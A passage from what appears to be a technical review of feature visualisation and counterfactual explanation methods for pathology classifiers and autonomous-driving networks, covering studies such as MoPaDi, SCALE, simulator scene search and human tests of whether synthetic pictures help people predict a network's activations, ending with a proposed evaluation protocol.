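The MoPaDi study used some of the same colorectal data as Gustav and colleagues. When MoPaDi changed images of tumour into images of normal bowel lining, abnormal nuclei and disorganised growth disappeared, and cells resembling mucus-producing goblet cells appeared. The images were much more realistic than class visualisations. In a separate test with 300 images, three pathologists and a trainee mistook 41.7% of the synthetic images for real ones.

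MoPaDi can also help separate the effects of staining from those of tissue structure. The researchers did this for a classifier that predicts microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that can affect the choice of treatment. Many of the edited patches had changed colour, which suggested that the classifier might rely on staining. The researchers therefore made two hybrids from each pair of original and edited patches, one with the original structure and the new staining, and one with the new structure and the original staining.

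Suppose the original patch has a logit of 0, new staining alone raises it to 1, new structure alone raises it to 6, and both together raise it to 9. Staining adds 1 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second, so its average contribution is 2. Structure adds 6 or 8, an average of 7. In the actual study, edits towards instability raised the logit by a median of 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from staining. The separation is approximate, because the program that transfers staining may alter the structure slightly, but it still estimates how much colour matters, which the class visualisations of Gustav and colleagues could not do.

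The main limitation of MoPaDi is that it explains only classifiers built on its own encoder. The researchers ran the edited patches through three classifiers based on other foundation models, and the classifiers' predictions generally moved in the intended direction. An auditor could test a hospital's classifier this way, but the edits would still be based on the features MoPaDi's classifier uses and might miss a cue that only the hospital's classifier relies on.

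In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) combined sparse features with a generator and extended the edits to whole slides. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 141 million patches from 32 groups of cancers. To test a change, such as from normal colon to tumour, the program selects the feature most closely associated with the new class. It shifts the representation of selected patches towards typical examples of that feature, and a diffusion model generates an image from the result. The program then runs the altered slide through the original classifier.

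| Change | Patches edited | Predicted probability of new class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, growth pattern 4 to 5 | About 1% | Over 0.9 |
| Normal colon to tumour | About 6% | Nearly 1 |
| Normal kidney to tumour | About 25% | Nearly 1 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-positive to HPV-negative | 50% | Nearly 1 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 100% | About 0.7 |

HPV is the human papillomavirus, which causes some of these cancers. The table shows how much of the tissue has to change before the prediction does, which a class visualisation does not. A pathologist could ask, for example, whether changing 1% of a prostate slide should be enough. The figures also depend on the generator, so the weak result in the last row could mean that the classifier needs a lot of evidence for HPV, or that the generator produces less convincing images of HPV-positive tissue.

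Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two pathologists assessing each case. In 58 of 60 assessments, they found the edited image more consistent with the new class than the original was. They also preferred it to the images from two simpler methods in 55 of 60 assessments. One of these methods changed a single sparse feature, which often produced artefacts or unintended changes. Changing a single feature may therefore be a poor way to edit an image, even when the feature looks clear in its dataset examples.

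These ratings, like the kappa of the atlases, measure readability. The change in the prediction is closer to a test of faithfulness, because it shows how the classifier responds to the altered tissue. Qin and colleagues suggest two warning signs. If the prediction changes but no medically relevant structure does, the classifier may rely on a spurious cue such as staining. If such a structure clearly changes but the prediction does not, the classifier may not be using what a pathologist would consider decisive.

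A generator can also cause a false alarm. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that synthetic tissue may contain artefacts or violate biological constraints, such as the normal shape of a nucleus. If the classifier responds to such an artefact, the prediction will change for a reason unrelated to the intended edit. An engineer can check for this by having the generator rebuild the patches without editing them. If that alone raises the prediction from 0.02 to 0.60, and the edited patches then score 0.90, the generator may account for most of the total rise.

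## Use on driving systems

Researchers have applied feature visualisation to driving far less often than to medical images. The most informative study used a simulator and replaced the standard method with a search through scenes from a learned generator. A few other studies have visualised networks that classify three-dimensional shapes of the kind a laser scanner records. Most attempts to explain a driving network use heat maps, edited versions of real scenes or, in the newest models, written reasons that the model produces alongside its decisions.

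### A thin record

*Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (2021), a review by Zablocki and colleagues of networks that learn to drive by imitating people, found that explanations of individual neurons were little used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) defines a visual explanation as one that shows which parts of an image influenced the vehicle, a definition that describes attribution maps. What it calls a "global" explanation covers all the main decisions of one journey, such as why the car changed its route halfway, rather than the whole model.

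Their summary table lists 38 studies from 2016 to 2022, and activation maximisation is not among the methods. The table therefore contains no feature visualisation of a traffic-sign classifier, a pedestrian detector or a network that labels the parts of a road scene. One of the studies concerns road-scene labelling, but it treats the labelled scene as the explanation. An engineer can see from such a scene that the network has labelled a cyclist as road, but not why it did so.

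A traffic-sign classifier would be an easy place to start because it takes a small colour image and assigns one class, much like the photograph classifiers on which feature visualisation worked. Signs also have the sharp edges and familiar shapes that made artificial brain lesions recognisable. An engineer could check whether the picture for "stop" contains an octagon and letters or just a lot of red, but even a good result would teach the engineer little about the network that decides when to brake.

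Newer reviews describe a similar preference for explaining single decisions. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field into five uses, from networks designed to be interpretable to monitors that check a network while it runs. SHAP was the most frequent method in the 84 papers they reviewed, according to Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) in *Output Type Before Quality*. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs and returns a ranked list. SHAP, heat maps and attention are the dominant explanation methods in the development and testing of driving models. Carmakers may also use feature visualisation internally without publishing the results.

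### Searching a simulator for dangerous scenes

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent is a network that chooses actions in a game or simulator, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward it earns. In one common design, the network outputs a value for each action, an estimate of the future reward if the agent takes it.

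The researchers first tried ordinary activation maximisation on an agent that plays Atari video games. Whether they used total variation, blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling or cropping, the pictures raised the chosen output but looked nothing like the game. The researchers think that these agents learn features too simple to build a recognisable picture, which seems plausible, since a network that needs only the position of a ball doesn't have to represent the rest of the screen. Because they ran this test on a game, it doesn't prove that the standard method would fail on a driving agent.

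They then trained a generator on 10,000 frames recorded while the agent was acting. It was an autoencoder, which rebuilds each frame from a short code. An ordinary autoencoder tends to lose small objects, because a ball of a few pixels contributes almost nothing to the total error. The researchers therefore gave more weight to errors at pixels that influenced the agent's action, and penalised any difference between the agent's outputs for the original and rebuilt frames. A third penalty kept the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random code would produce a plausible frame.

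To check the generator, they had the agent play using only rebuilt frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14 with real frames, −8 with frames from an ordinary autoencoder and 14 with frames from the improved one. In Q*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with the improved generator, so the rebuilt frames lacked something the agent needed. The published scores cover three games but not the driving simulator, where the same check would have been valuable.

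With the generator in place, the program searches for a code x that minimises

E(x) = T(x) + αR(x)

R is a penalty on unusual codes, α sets its weight, and T is a target that the engineer chooses and the program computes from the agent's outputs for the generated scene. To find scenes that favour braking, the engineer can set T to minus the value of "brake". To find scenes in which every action has a low value, the researchers used a smooth version of the highest value:

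T⁻ = Σ qᵢ e^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the value of action i, and β controls how close the result is to the maximum. If braking has a value of 1 and steering a value of 3, then β = 2 gives 2.96, just below the maximum of 3. Reducing T⁻ lowers the value of even the best action, so the search leads to scenes where the network assigns every action a low value.

Researchers used the method to find a fault in an agent that played Seaquest, a submarine game. They generated pictures that maximised the value of each action in turn, and many showed an almost empty oxygen meter. Surfacing is the only sensible action then, yet such pictures appeared for all the other actions too. The researchers then watched the agent play and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions.

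Two experiments used a driving simulator. The first agent learned to drive fast while avoiding swerves and pedestrians. Its input covered eight successive moments, each with a greyscale image, a depth map and a map that labelled every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Scenes that favoured braking mostly contained moving cars and people, as one would hope. But one of the three published samples showed an empty road, which the researchers took as evidence of unnecessary braking. The picture doesn't show how often the agent would brake on an empty road in the simulator.

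The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers used the pictures to make a prediction and then tested it. They trained an agent in a town where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated 16 scenes with low predicted reward. These contained red lights, other cars and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person, so the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned how bad it is to hit someone. When they moved the agent to a town where pedestrians looked at their phones while crossing, it ran pedestrians over.

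The warning from the pictures was correct, but the absence of a hazard from them is weak evidence of what the agent has learned. The generator had learned from the careful town, so it may have been unable to draw a person stepping in front of the car, whatever the agent had learned. The researchers showed that 73% of the generated scenes differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, but a scene can differ that much because cars and buildings are rearranged, without showing a new kind of event. Sixteen scenes is also a small sample. If near-collisions made up 10% of the scenes that the search tends to find, there would still be a 19% chance (0.9 to the power of 16) of seeing none.

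An engineer could distinguish between these explanations by adding a pedestrian to a recorded frame, directly in front of the car. If the generator cannot rebuild that frame, the absence of pedestrians from its pictures is weak evidence about the agent. The engineer can also run the edited frame through the agent and check the predicted reward. Someone who knew how pedestrians had behaved during training might have thought of this test without any pictures, but visualisation would be more useful for finding unplanned gaps in the training data.

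### Point clouds from laser scanners

Many self-driving cars carry a *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It produces a *point cloud*, a list of positions in space. *Visualizing Global Explanations of Point Cloud DNNs* (Tan, 2022) applied activation maximisation to three networks that classify point clouds. The program moved points instead of changing the brightness of pixels. Most of the experiments used PointNet, an early network for point clouds, and ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes.

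The program started from random points and raised the class activation, but it produced a shapeless cloud in which individual points had moved outwards. This probably has to do with how PointNet combines its points. It computes a set of features for each point and keeps only the highest value of each feature across the cloud. If three points have the values 2, 5 and 3 for some feature, only the second affects the result, so the gradient for that feature moves only that point. The usual regularisers don't solve this, because total variation compares neighbouring pixels and the points in a list have no fixed neighbours.

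Starting from a real object gave a clear outline, but the outline came from that object, not from the network. Tan therefore added a learned generator, which in the simplest version was an autoencoder. Another version added random noise during training and a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated objects from real ones.

| Starting point or generator | Difference in network features | Distance from real objects |
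|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.016 | 0.245 |
| Average of a class | 0.097 | 0.230 |
| One real object | 0.071 | 0.085 |
| Autoencoder | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| Autoencoder with discriminator and noise | 0.014 | 0.074 |

Lower is better in both columns. The second column compares PointNet's internal responses to generated and real objects, and its score is the same for the shapeless random clouds as for the autoencoder's recognisable shapes. Fel and colleagues used a similar measure to assess the realism of MACO's pictures, so such scores should be treated with caution, although the problem may be worse for point clouds. The third column, which gives the average distance from each generated point to the nearest point on a real object of the same class, is more sensible.

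The plain autoencoder produced the most stable shapes, but they were all very similar, while the version with noise produced more varied ones. Tan considered human ratings too subjective and relied on calculated scores and printed examples. The study therefore doesn't establish how well other people can read the shapes.

Tan also used the visualisations to investigate errors. PointNet had classified some objects labelled "plant" as vases. The synthetic plants and vases had clearly different outlines, which suggested that the network had not confused the two classes. The misclassified objects were plants standing in vases, so the labels were ambiguous. Someone could have found this by looking at the objects, but the visualisations helped to rule out a fault in the network.

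Of two later methods, *DAM* (2024) uses a diffusion model as its generator, while *Flow AM* (2024) uses no generative model and reports clearer and more representative shapes than methods based on traditional regularisers. Avoiding a generator could be useful for driving, because a generator trained on complete objects would fill in parts that the sensor does not record. A lidar records only the side of a car that faces it, and a distant pedestrian may be just a handful of points. Because lidar scans are incomplete, Tan's results show only how activation maximisation behaves on point clouds, not what a detector in a car has learned.

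### Heat maps and edited scenes

Bojarski and colleagues developed VisualBackProp, a method that shows which pixels contribute to a network's prediction. They tested it on end-to-end driving, in which one network turns a camera image directly into a steering command. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe the method as a useful debugging tool.

The program averages the channels in each convolutional layer into one map. It enlarges the deepest map to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two, and repeats this with each earlier map until the result is the size of the image. Suppose the deepest map has a value of 0.8 at a lane marking and 0.1 at a cloud, and an earlier map has 0.5 at both because both contain edges. The products are 0.40 and 0.05, so the lane marking stands out. The deep layers determine which region is highlighted, and the early layers add fine detail. But the calculation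 leaves out the final layers, which compute the steering angle, so the map can't show whether the marking contributed to a left or right turn.

Other researchers have built *attention* into the driving network, so that it weights each region of the image before choosing an action. Kim and Canny added a second step that checks which highlighted regions affect the steering. Without this check, an engineer might mistake a highlighted region for an influential one. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites work in which Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving network never used.

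Counterfactual images can show what would have to change in a scene for a car to drive on instead of stopping. STEEX, by Jacob and colleagues, uses a pretrained image generator to change the style of a real driving scene while keeping its layout. It might change the colour of a traffic light, but it could not move a parked van. OCTET, by Zemni and colleagues, represents the objects in the scene separately and can change their positions too. If shifting the van slightly towards the kerb changes the decision from "stop" to "go", an engineer learns that the van's position affected that decision.

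These methods start from a real scene, so the engineer only has to interpret the changes, though someone must first choose the scene. Rupprecht and colleagues needed recordings to train their generator but did not have to know in advance which situation would be dangerous.

### Models that combine vision, language and action

The newest driving models are often *vision-language-action models*, which process camera images and text and produce a planned path and a written account of their reasoning. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists interpretability among their clear advantages, but also describes matching verbal reasoning to continuous control as a core challenge. This weakens the case for interpretability, because a written reason explains the driving only if the two are connected.

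A model that produces an action and its reason in the same pass can still base them on different parts of the image. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* therefore goes too far in arguing that this design can eliminate mismatches between the two. If the stated reason is "slowing for the pedestrian", an engineer can test it by removing the pedestrian from the image and checking whether the car still slows down.

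Priyadershi and colleagues examined the written reasons a driving model gave for its actions on 1,996 real driving clips. Each reason named an action, a target and a cause. They altered the clips in seven ways, including adding fog, motion blur and extra brightness. The stated action changed in 10% of cases with motion blur and in 21% with extra brightness. This shows that the text is sensitive to the image, but not that the stated cause determined the path. They could not use Grad-CAM for comparison because it does not work with the model's architecture.

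Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tested the path directly. They took 210 street scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and used an image generator to remove one object at a time. They then compared the paths that Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, planned before and after each removal. The model produces several random paths for each scene, so the researchers averaged these and measured how far the average path moved:

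AD = (1/T) Σ ‖p′ₜ − pₜ‖

Here pₜ and p′ₜ are the planned positions at time step t before and after the removal, and T is the number of steps. If the positions at three steps move by 0, 0.3 and 0.9 metres, the average deviation (AD) is 0.4 metres.

| Object removed | Number | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
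| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |

Despite their small size, traffic lights affected the path more than cars did. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. These averages cover only the 119 lights whose colour the researchers' program could identify.

The results for single objects are much less consistent. When Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene, and about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. They conclude that the model responds to a scene as a whole. If two red lights and a person on a crossing are all reasons for the car to stop, removing one of them may have little effect on the model's output.

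Random variation could also explain much of the instability. The average path can shift between runs even when nobody edits the scene. If that shift were 0.3 metres, a deviation of 0.35 metres for a car would mean very little. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's, which is about what chance would produce and so fits this explanation. An engineer who repeats the experiment should therefore measure the variation on unedited scenes first.

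Panda and colleagues also looked inside the model. A vision encoder passes information to a language model, which passes it to a separate network that plans the path. They tried the *logit lens*, which converts a language model's intermediate activations into probabilities for words. Removing an object barely changed the probability of its name, and removing a bus could even make "bus" slightly more probable. They conclude that the model represents the layout of a scene and not a list of named objects, and that standard tools for language models don't transfer well to it. But the logit lens can only detect information in a form that matches the model's vocabulary, so the model might still represent a bus in some other way.

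The researchers also measured the change at the point where the language model hands over to the planning network. About 17% of removals caused a below-median change there but an above-median change in the accuracy of the path. The researchers think that some influence bypasses the handover point. If so, a feature visualisation of that point would miss it. But a below-median change at the handover point could still have affected the path, because the planning network greatly amplified small changes. The handover point also evidently carries some of the relevant information, since 25% of removals would fall into this group if the two measurements were unrelated.

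### Obstacles to visualising a driving model

Activation maximisation needs a single number to optimise, but a driving model produces a path. An engineer has to reduce the path to a number, such as the planned speed two seconds ahead, and this choice determines what the visualisation shows. A scene that minimises this speed might contain a red light, a sharp bend or a queue of traffic. If the model samples its path at random, as Alpamayo 1 does, the program also has to average over several paths at every optimisation step. Some cars use separate networks for detecting objects and planning a route, which gives the engineer simpler units to visualise. But a clear image for "pedestrian" in the detector doesn't show whether the planner slows down for one.

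In video, movement must also be realistic. A program that can change every frame separately may produce a pedestrian who jumps across the road in a tenth of a second. A penalty on differences between frames would prevent this, but it would also hide any response to fast movement, much as a total variation penalty hides sharp edges. Rupprecht and colleagues avoided such a penalty because their generator produced all the frames together. But their published pictures show only the first of the eight frames, so readers can't judge whether the movement was realistic.

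A synthesised driving scene must also be consistent across sensors. The cars that recorded nuScenes had six cameras and a lidar, and a real child standing where two cameras' fields of view overlap would appear in both images and in the point cloud. Activation maximisation does not by itself enforce this consistency, and it may put the child in whichever input raises the activation most. Panda and colleagues simplified their experiment by blanking every camera except the front one and using a single still image. This let them edit one object at a time, but it also meant testing the model under conditions unlike normal driving.

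A regulariser that rewards probable scenes makes rare hazards harder to find. Suppose the program maximises a(x) + λ log p(x), where a(x) is the activation and p(x) is the scene's probability. If one scene is a million times less likely than another, its log p(x) is lower by 13.8, so with λ = 1 it wins only if its activation is at least 13.8 higher. A lower λ makes it easier to find a hazard such as a mattress falling from a lorry, but it also lets in impossible scenes. Engineers could reduce this problem by training the generator on simulated accidents, although it would still cover only the kinds of accident that somebody had thought to simulate.

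Feature visualisation also cannot detect hazards on the road ahead. MACO takes up to half a minute to make a picture, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 400 metres in half a minute. A faster computer would not help, because the picture is not about the scene in front of the car. Engineers can use such pictures before a release to choose situations for testing, as Rupprecht and colleagues did with distracted pedestrians. They would have to make new pictures after each update that changes the network's weights.

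## Whether people can predict a network's behaviour from the images

An engineer who uses synthetic pictures to choose test scenes assumes that the pictures help people predict how a network will respond to new images. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing people the pictures for one unit and asking which of two new images activates that unit more. This test is stricter than naming what a picture shows, which the pathologists did with synthetic tissue, because someone can recognise a gland in a picture and still be wrong about which slides raise the logit.

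### One trial from start to finish

Borowski and colleagues designed the task for the channels of GoogLeNet. To prepare a trial, they ran 50,000 photographs through the network and ranked them by one channel's average activation. They took one test photograph from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom.

The participant sees the two test photographs in the middle of a screen. Nine reference images that activate the channel strongly are on one side, and nine that activate it least are on the other. The reference images are either all synthetic or all real, but the test photographs are always real, because people want to understand what a network does with real inputs.

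Suppose the channel responds to stripes. The synthetic pictures on one side show black and white bands, those on the other show smooth patches of colour, and the test photographs show a zebra and a bowl of soup. The participant decides that the zebra fits the bands better and clicks a number below it, from 1 for "not confident" to 3 for "very confident". The screen then shows the correct answer. Many real trials are much harder, but the researchers also include a few with an obvious answer to detect participants who aren't paying attention.

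Someone who guesses every time will be right in about 50% of trials. If a person knows the answer in a fraction k of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 82% corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials.

### Synthetic pictures against real photographs

In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten people familiar with image networks judged 45 channels and scored 82% on average with synthetic pictures as references. With real photographs, they scored 92% and answered almost four seconds faster. Without any reference images, they scored close to 50%.

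The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people and 80 channels. People scored 72% with synthetic pictures and 91% with real ones. Scores were lowest when people saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, at about 65% with a synthetic picture and 73% with a real photograph. Many publications show a single synthetic picture per unit, which was the least helpful arrangement in this experiment.

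Real reference photographs look more like the test photographs, which could give them an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues consider the comparison fair because explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. But real photographs can lead people to the right answer for the wrong reason. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most strongly may all show dogs on grass. A participant who thinks the channel detects grass will still choose the test photograph of a dog on a lawn.

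### Hiding part of the image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked participants to choose which of two altered copies of a photograph activated a channel more. The original photograph activated the channel strongly, and each copy had a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part of it. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other.

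Both copies show the same dog on the same lawn, so recognising the general subject doesn't help. If the channel responds to the eyes, the participant has to choose the copy in which they are visible, and someone who thinks it responds to grass may well choose the wrong one. This task comes closer to testing causal understanding than the two-photograph task, in which people only need to know what tends to accompany a high activation. Someone who knows what causes an activation can predict what will happen when the cause is changed, and covering part of a photograph is a change of that kind.

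The difference would matter for a pneumonia classifier if most of its highest-scoring X-rays showed both hazy lungs and a breathing tube. A radiologist who wrongly thought the classifier relied on the tube could still pick which of two patients' X-rays would score higher. The error would show only if someone covered the tube in one copy of an X-ray and the haze in another, then compared the scores.

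The researchers recruited people online and assigned 50 to each of five groups, which saw different reference images. Two of the researchers also answered all the questions.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Nine synthetic pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Nine real photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five real photographs and four synthetic pictures | 67% | 68% |
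| Nine real photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |

Online participants who saw synthetic pictures scored 68% according to the paper's summary and 67% according to its detailed results. The four groups that saw reference images did not differ significantly from one another, but all did better than the group that saw none.

People scored 60% without reference images because they could guess that the main object in a photograph mattered. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63%. The score with synthetic pictures should therefore be compared with 60%, not with the 50% expected by chance. With synthetic pictures, people made about 33 errors in every 100 trials, instead of 40. The experiment was designed to detect the advantage claimed by supporters, that synthetic pictures isolate the causes of an activation better than real photographs do,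 and it showed no such advantage.

The gains for some units may be larger than the average. A square of fixed size can miss part of what a channel responds to, and in some trials the two copies produced fairly similar activations. People tended to do better when the activations differed more.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the two-photograph task again to test whether larger networks are easier to understand. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. People did not score better on larger networks or on networks trained on more images. They scored around 80%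 on every network when the references were real photographs. They scored lower with synthetic pictures on every network where these were tested. The researchers did not test synthetic pictures on the two vision transformers, because the usual method produced incoherent pictures for them.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. Scores with synthetic pictures fell nearly to chance, and scores with real photographs also dropped sharply. The 82% in the original experiment therefore describes the cases in which the pictures help most. This is a serious limitation for a hospital, because most of its X-rays will be far from the most extreme 1% for a given unit.

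Participants' confidence was also an unreliable guide to whether they were right when they saw synthetic pictures. Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for two networks at most, compared with almost all the networks when participants saw real photographs.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each test image, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is Δ₊ for the correct test image and Δ₋ for the other, the probability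 of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

where α sets how strongly similarity affects the choice. Suppose the correct image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other image has 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ₊ is 0.3, Δ₋ is −0.1 and, with α = 5, the probability is 88%. The average over 20 such trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

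These scores correlated with people's scores at 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for network averages. The correlation for individual units was close to its maximum of about 0.82, which is set by noise in the human scores. The researchers also used the program to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest for people. When 236 new participants took the test, they did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

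The researchers used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate photograph classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In one network they followed through training, the average score rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which more complex ones later replace. Similarly, full retraining made Carloni's chest X-ray classifiers more accurate but their pictures harder to interpret.

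The main results used real photographs as references, so they mostly show how readable units are from dataset examples. The program also may not work on medical images, because two X-rays can differ only by a faint shadow, which a measure of general similarity may miss. A hospital could use the score to rank units, but it should first compare the ranking with its own radiologists' answers for a sample of units.

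### A flaw in the two-photograph task

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can succeed at the two-photograph task by elimination. If the weakly activating references show maize and one of the test photographs also shows maize, the other photograph is probably the answer. To measure this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a widely used photograph network, and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

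These baselines can change a comparison between networks. In the 2023 study, people scored about 26 points above the baseline for the transformer and 23 points above the baseline for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to understand because people's raw score for it was higher, at 83% compared with 80% for the transformer.

Colin and colleagues therefore used two other tasks that had no wrong option to eliminate. Participants saw a MACO visualisation of a sparse autoencoder feature, nine real photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps showing where it was active in each photograph. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in words.

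The clicking score runs from 0 to 100, with 50 for a spot of average activation and 100 for the peak. Suppose the average activation is higher than the activation at 70% of the pixels, and someone clicks on a spot with higher activation than 91% of them. In rank order, that spot is 70% of the way from the average to the peak, so the click scores 85. Random clicks would average 40 in this example, so a score of 50 is not exactly chance level. The activation at each spot comes from a heat map, which is only an estimate.

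The researchers analysed answers from 377 people about six vision transformers. The median clicking score was 86 for the larger of two networks trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four foundation models. Participants gave the most confident descriptions for the foundation model DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score. The same mismatch could occur in hospitals whose classifiers are built on foundation models.

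### Newer pictures and vision-language models

Newer visualisation methods have produced better results, at least with networks trained on photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), for example, describes an occlusion test in which MACO's images did better than the older Fourier ones.

Görgün and colleagues gave 42 people a choice task on nine inner neurons of ResNet-50. People were right 95% of the time with pictures from VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier. If each person answered one question per neuron, each method received 126 answers, and VITAL led MACO by only eight. The comparison had no group without pictures, so it doesn't show how much any method helped.

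Researchers have also begun to use vision-language models, which connect images with text, to assess visualisations or people's descriptions of them. Colin and colleagues used one, CLIP, to measure how well each description matched the photographs that activated the feature. CLIP was also the model that named the classes of VITAL's and MACO's pictures. For ResNet-50, it named only 13% of MACO's pictures correctly, yet people who saw MACO's class pictures for the same network in the choice task were right 93% of the time. Naming a picture from a long list of classes is much harder than choosing between two options, so people may be able to use a picture that CLIP misnames. Correct naming also doesn't show that people could predict an activation from the picture. None of these studies gave a vision-language model the two-photograph task, though Zimmermann and colleagues propose something similar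 as a next step for their automated score.

### The reply from defenders

Defenders of feature visualisation can object that these experiments do not test the pictures as they are normally used. Researchers such as Olah and colleagues look at synthetic pictures together with dataset examples, have long experience, and study many units in the same network.

The occlusion experiment is the best evidence on whether synthetic pictures and real photographs work better together. People who saw both scored 67%, the same as those who saw only one kind. But they saw five real photographs instead of nine, so the experiment doesn't show what synthetic pictures would add to a full set of real ones. Colin and colleagues showed a full set alongside the synthetic picture, but all their participants saw the same combination, so we don't know how much the synthetic picture contributed.

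Expertise made little difference in the experiments that examined it. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and other participants, and the two researchers in the occlusion study did only slightly better than the public with synthetic pictures. But their expertise was in neural networks, and the images were everyday photographs. A radiologist might notice something in a synthetic X-ray that an engineer would miss, but none of these experiments tested that.

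The argument about studying many units is harder to assess. Borowski and colleagues found that units chosen for their clear pictures were not significantly easier to predict than random ones, so an unlucky choice of units probably doesn't explain the results. But the experiments don't rule out that someone who spends weeks tracing how units connect may learn things that no participant could learn from a few seconds with each one. Even so, that would be little help to a doctor who receives one picture for "pneumonia" and has no time to study the rest of the network.

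### A test for a hospital or vehicle team

These experiments all used networks trained on everyday photographs, so a hospital or vehicle team would need to test its own model. The occlusion task is the better choice because a correct answer depends more on knowing what causes the activation. The protocol below adapts the published designs.

1. Choose 84 units at random from the layers of interest before anyone sees their pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues used this number in 2023 after calculating how many units they needed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. If the budget is limited, it is better to keep the number of units high and collect fewer answers for each. In a pilot by Colin and colleagues, testing fewer units made the average less unstable than asking only a few questions about each.
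2. Take the test images from scans or drives that the model was not trained on. Half should activate the unit very strongly, and half should come from its ordinary range. Make two copies of each image and cover a different area in each, one where this lowers the activation a lot and one where it has little effect.
3. Divide the readers at random into three groups of 21. One group sees no reference images, one sees nine dataset examples, and one sees the same nine examples plus nine synthetic pictures.
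4. Give each reader some practice, then 40 scored trials and five with obvious answers. Don't reveal the correct answers during the scored trials, because readers could learn about the model from them.
5. Compare the groups' scores on the same units, and report the results for strong and ordinary images separately.

The people making the predictions should be those who will use the explanation, such as radiologists or test engineers. A plain pale square covering part of a lung may resemble disease and raise the classifier's logit. The team should instead fill the area with healthy tissue from another X-ray, and check that doing the same to a healthy lung has little effect. In a road scene, the team could use a patch of matching road or sky.

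The baseline is the score of the group without reference images, rather than the 50% expected by chance. A reasonable threshold for a useful result is a gain of 10 percentage points over that baseline, the difference that Zimmermann and colleagues considered relevant in practice. The team should set this threshold before the test begins. The seven-point gain in the published occlusion experiment would fall short of it.

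With 840 answers per group, the measured gain would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. This assumes scores around 65%, a true gain that typically varies by 15 points between units, and readers who differ in skill by about 5 points. A hospital with only seven readers per group would have an uncertainty of about 10 points, so it could detect only a large effect.

The invented results below show how a team could interpret the scores.

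| No images | Dataset examples | Examples and synthetic pictures | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 63% | No useful gain from either kind of image |
| 60% | 74% | 75% | Dataset examples help, and synthetic pictures add little |
| 60% | 65% | 77% | Synthetic pictures add useful information |

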